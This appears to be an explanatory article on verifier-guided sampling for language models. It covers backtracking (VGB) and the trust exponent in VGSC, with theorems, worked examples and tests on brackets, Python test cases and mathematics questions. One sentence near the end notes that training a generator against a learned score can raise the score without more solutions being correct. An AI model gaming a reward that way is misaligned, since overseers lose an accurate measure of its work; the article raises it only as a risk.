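When the verifier's values are exact, the weights for adding a step always sum to the value of the current partial solution. The program therefore has a 50 percent chance of removing a step on each move, except at the start, where there is nothing to remove, and at a finished solution, where it can't add anything. Verifier errors change this chance. Suppose the possible next steps have a total weight of 0.3. If the current partial solution also scores 0.3, the chance of removing a step is 50 percent. If the verifier overrates the partial solution at 0.6, the chance rises to 67 percent, and if it underrates it at 0.1, the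 chance falls to 25 percent.

Backtracking corrects for the verifier's delay. After VGB adds a digit, the verifier's scores for the next possible strings show whether that digit was a one or a zero. At most points in the string, VGB removes the last digit in 65 percent of its moves when that digit is a zero and in 41 percent when it is a one.

We can work through the three-letter example with strings of two letters. After a first letter of a or b, the true value is 2/3, because only c can spoil the string. Suppose the score after a is 10 percent too high, at 0.733, and the program can check finished strings exactly. Leaving out the moves in which it does nothing, its choices are:

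| Current string | Remove the letter | Add a | Add b | Add c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| a | 52.4% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0% |
| b | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

The inflated score makes the program start with `a` too often but also backtrack from `a` too often. In the long run the two effects cancel out, so the program spends equal time on each of the four correct strings, `aa`, `ab`, `ba` and `bb`, whereas one-way sampling would begin 52.4 percent of its strings with `a`.

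This balance takes time to develop. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished solution to save computation, which they acknowledge can bias the result. If we stopped there in our example, 51.2 percent of the strings would begin with "a", so about half of the original bias would remain.

### Conditions and guarantees

The main theorem has two conditions. The program must be able to check finished solutions exactly, and the score of every partial solution must be within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. If both hold, VGB's finished solutions come as close to the right proportions as we like, provided the walk is long enough. A less accurate verifier lengthens the walk but doesn't limit the final accuracy. For a solution with H steps and an allowed difference of δ from the right proportions, the walk takes about

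H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

moves, leaving out constants and smaller factors. If the scores can be wrong by a factor of two, the walk is about 16 times as long as with exact scores.

If the walk ends on an unfinished solution, the program has to start again. The probability of ending on a finished one is at least 1 ÷ (8(1 + ε)H), so getting one takes on the order of H³ moves, or 64 million for 400 letters. A modified walk that stays longer at finished solutions reduces this to the order of H². VGB is still slower than one-way sampling, which needs only 400 moves but keeps its bias. When correct solutions are rare, VGB is far faster than unguided sampling, which would take about 10⁷⁰ attempts here to write a complete string with no c.

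A learned verifier probably won't be within a fixed factor of the truth for every partial solution. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that assumes a limit only on the average error over the beginnings of correct solutions. The limit applies to both score ÷ true value and true value ÷ score, so neither large overestimates nor large underestimates can be common. This theorem doesn't require an exact final check.

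Its guarantee is much weaker. For all but a fraction δ of the target, VGB writes each correct solution with at least δ ÷ (48H(1 + ε)²) of its proper probability. For a ten-step solution with ε and δ both at 0.1, a correct solution could be about 5,800 times rarer than it should be. The number of moves grows with H⁵ and with 1/δ⁴. The theorem shows that the loss doesn't grow exponentially with length, but it is little help in predicting how a practical search would perform. Someone who only wants one correct solution can run VGB many times and check the results, as in best-of-N.

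### Tests on brackets and Python

Rohatgi and colleagues first tested VGB on small problems, using networks that learned the values from samples. On strings of 5 to 10 letters drawn from a three-letter alphabet, VGB came closer to the right proportions than one-way sampling did, and its advantage grew with string length.

Another test used a problem where some values are much harder to learn than others. The strings consist of blocks of four or five binary digits. Whether the sum of the other digits is odd or even determines the last digit of a block, which has to be zero. Networks learn such odd-or-even rules slowly, but they quickly learn to recognize a wrong last digit. Partway through training, the verifier therefore doesn't detect a mistake until one digit after the generator has made it. One-way sampling then gets each block right only half the time, and all of ten blocks right about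 once in 1,000 attempts. VGB found correct strings faster, even in running time, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks.

For the next test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model to write balanced brackets, a pattern called a Dyck grammar. For example, "[()]" is balanced and "([)]" is not. Each training string had 32 brackets, and about 80 percent of the brackets were square. The researchers then gave the model 16 round brackets to continue, an unusual beginning that it often completed wrongly. They trained a verifier on 10,000 of these completions.

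One test compared VGB with two methods that write several short blocks, choose one by its score and continue from there. One picks the block with the highest score, and the other picks at random in proportion to the scores. The settings ranged from 1 to 16 symbols per block and from 2 to 32 candidates. After the first few rounds of verifier training, none of these settings beat VGB in both accuracy and variety of correct completions. The comparison was fair in generator calls, since the largest settings made slightly more of them than VGB did. This test is the closest to ordinary guided search because the program had no exact check of the finished string.

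In the Python test, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The program could check finished test cases, so both VGB and one-way sampling returned only valid ones. The comparison measured whether the test cases had the right mix of lengths and types. VGB's error in the length distribution was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for one-way sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the mix of object types, and 37 percent of the test cases were distinct for both.

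VGB can also work without a trained verifier. In one experiment, the same small model had to write sentences without the letter e. The score came only from checking whether an e had appeared and multiplying the result by a constant for each token still to come. For a broad range of constants, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from one-way sampling. One-way sampling rules out tokens that contain the letter and chooses among the rest in proportion to the generator's probabilities. This can leave it with a sentence it can't continue sensibly, while VGB can go back and begin the phrase differently.

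These tests mostly measure how well VGB preserves the right proportions. None involves mathematical word problems or written arguments, so they don't show whether VGB would find more correct answers than beam search or best-of-N on such tasks. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of VGB's benefits require extra computation. In the three-letter test, the number of moves grew roughly with the square of the length when the verifier had plenty of training data, and could grow considerably faster when data was scarce.

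### Errors that backtracking can't repair

Backtracking helps only if later scores contain information that earlier ones lacked. Suppose exactly one string of 40 binary digits is correct, and the verifier gives every partial string of 20 digits or fewer a score of zero. The true values of these partial strings are at most about one in a million, so the absolute error is tiny, and training an OVM to minimize squared error would hardly penalize it. Yet the program has to find the first half by guessing, which takes about a million attempts, and adding two digits to the string, one to each half, would double that number.

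Adding a small constant to every score can help, because it prevents partial solutions with very low true values from scoring zero. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is enough for their second theorem to hold if every score's error is small relative to the generator's overall chance of success and the program is given that chance. The scores would therefore have to be extremely accurate on a problem the generator almost never solves.

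A verifier can also be accurate on the steps a generator ordinarily writes but inaccurate on the ones that get selected. In an extreme example from the paper, only strings that begin with 20 zeros can be correct, and the generator writes such a beginning about once in a million attempts. The verifier scores all other strings accurately. After the 20 zeros, it gives every continuation the same score, even though the target puts at least half of its weight on one string. The verifier's average error over the generator's usual output is about one in a million, but a program that relies on these scores alone can't tell which continuation to prefer, even if it can backtrack.

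Backtracking also can't correct a verifier that accepts a wrong finished solution. The first theorem assumes an exact final check, which is available for balanced brackets or a Lean proof but not for a mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows. Without that check, VGB returns each finished solution in proportion to the generator's probability times the verifier's final score, so it returns a wrong solution too often if the verifier overrates it. If the check compares only the final answer, VGB will also return flawed arguments that happen to end correctly. And it can't find a solution if the generator never proposes a step the solution needs.

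### How strongly to trust a score

VGSC, the method that accepts steps by chance, can't undo a step, but its exponent α determines how strongly the verifier influences the result. Fadeeva and colleagues define the target that VGSC tries to sample from as

target probability ∝ (generator's probability of the solution) × (verifier's score)^α

The trust exponent α sets how strongly the verifier's scores affect the target distribution. If α is 0, the program ignores the verifier. If α is 1 and the scores are accurate probabilities of being correct, the target contains correct solutions in the same proportions as the generator produces them, as in VGB. Higher values shift more probability to the solutions with the highest scores.

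They also derive a limit on the harm from verifier errors. Suppose the logarithm of every solution's score differs from the logarithm of its ideal score by at most δ. Then the probability of any set of solutions, such as all those with a certain answer, differs between the two targets by at most

tanh(αδ/2) ≤ αδ/2

where tanh is a function that stays close to its input for small values and levels off at 1. The next table gives this limit for δ = 0.1, which allows errors of about 10 percent in each score. The last column gives VGSC's average accuracy on five sets of questions with a small mathematics model as the generator.

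| α | Limit on the difference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 61.9% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 63.1% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 62.5% |

The best of the other methods, beam search followed by a vote, reached 60.7 percent. VGSC worked best at a setting where the formula guarantees little. The two columns are consistent because the limit describes the worst case and doesn't account for how much a useful verifier improves results. In a separate test on subsets of 100 questions, accuracy was usually highest with α between 3 and 5, so the best setting is uncertain.

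The limit also becomes weaker as solutions get longer, because small step errors compound, as in the three-letter example. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so if each of ten step scores is about 10 percent too high, δ is about 1 for the whole solution. The limit is then 0.46 with α at 1, but with α at 10 it is almost 1 and rules out almost nothing. The formula also applies only to the ideal target, and VGSC adds its own errors because it tries at most five proposals per step.

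Fadeeva and colleagues tested how verifier errors affect accuracy by adding random noise to the verifier's scores. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, but VGSC remained comparatively stable. Random noise is a mild test because a vote can cancel it out. A consistent preference for one kind of wrong solution does more damage. Training a generator against a learned score carries a similar risk, since the score can rise without more of the solutions being correct.

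One of their examples shows a consistent error of this kind. The question is whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. Without the verifier, a vote among the generator's solutions gave the right answer. But the verifier gave higher scores to solutions that answered no because pink is unrelated in meaning to parrots or property. Of three printed solutions, the two with the right answer scored 0.001 and 0.074, and the one with the wrong answer scored 0.416. The wrong solution has 5.6 times the weight of the better-scoring right one when α is 1, and about 30 million times the weight when α is 10.

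The low scores were partly deserved, because neither of the two solutions with the right answer mentioned the alphabet, and one argued for "no" before answering "yes". The verifier erred in giving a much higher score to an equally poor argument for the wrong answer.
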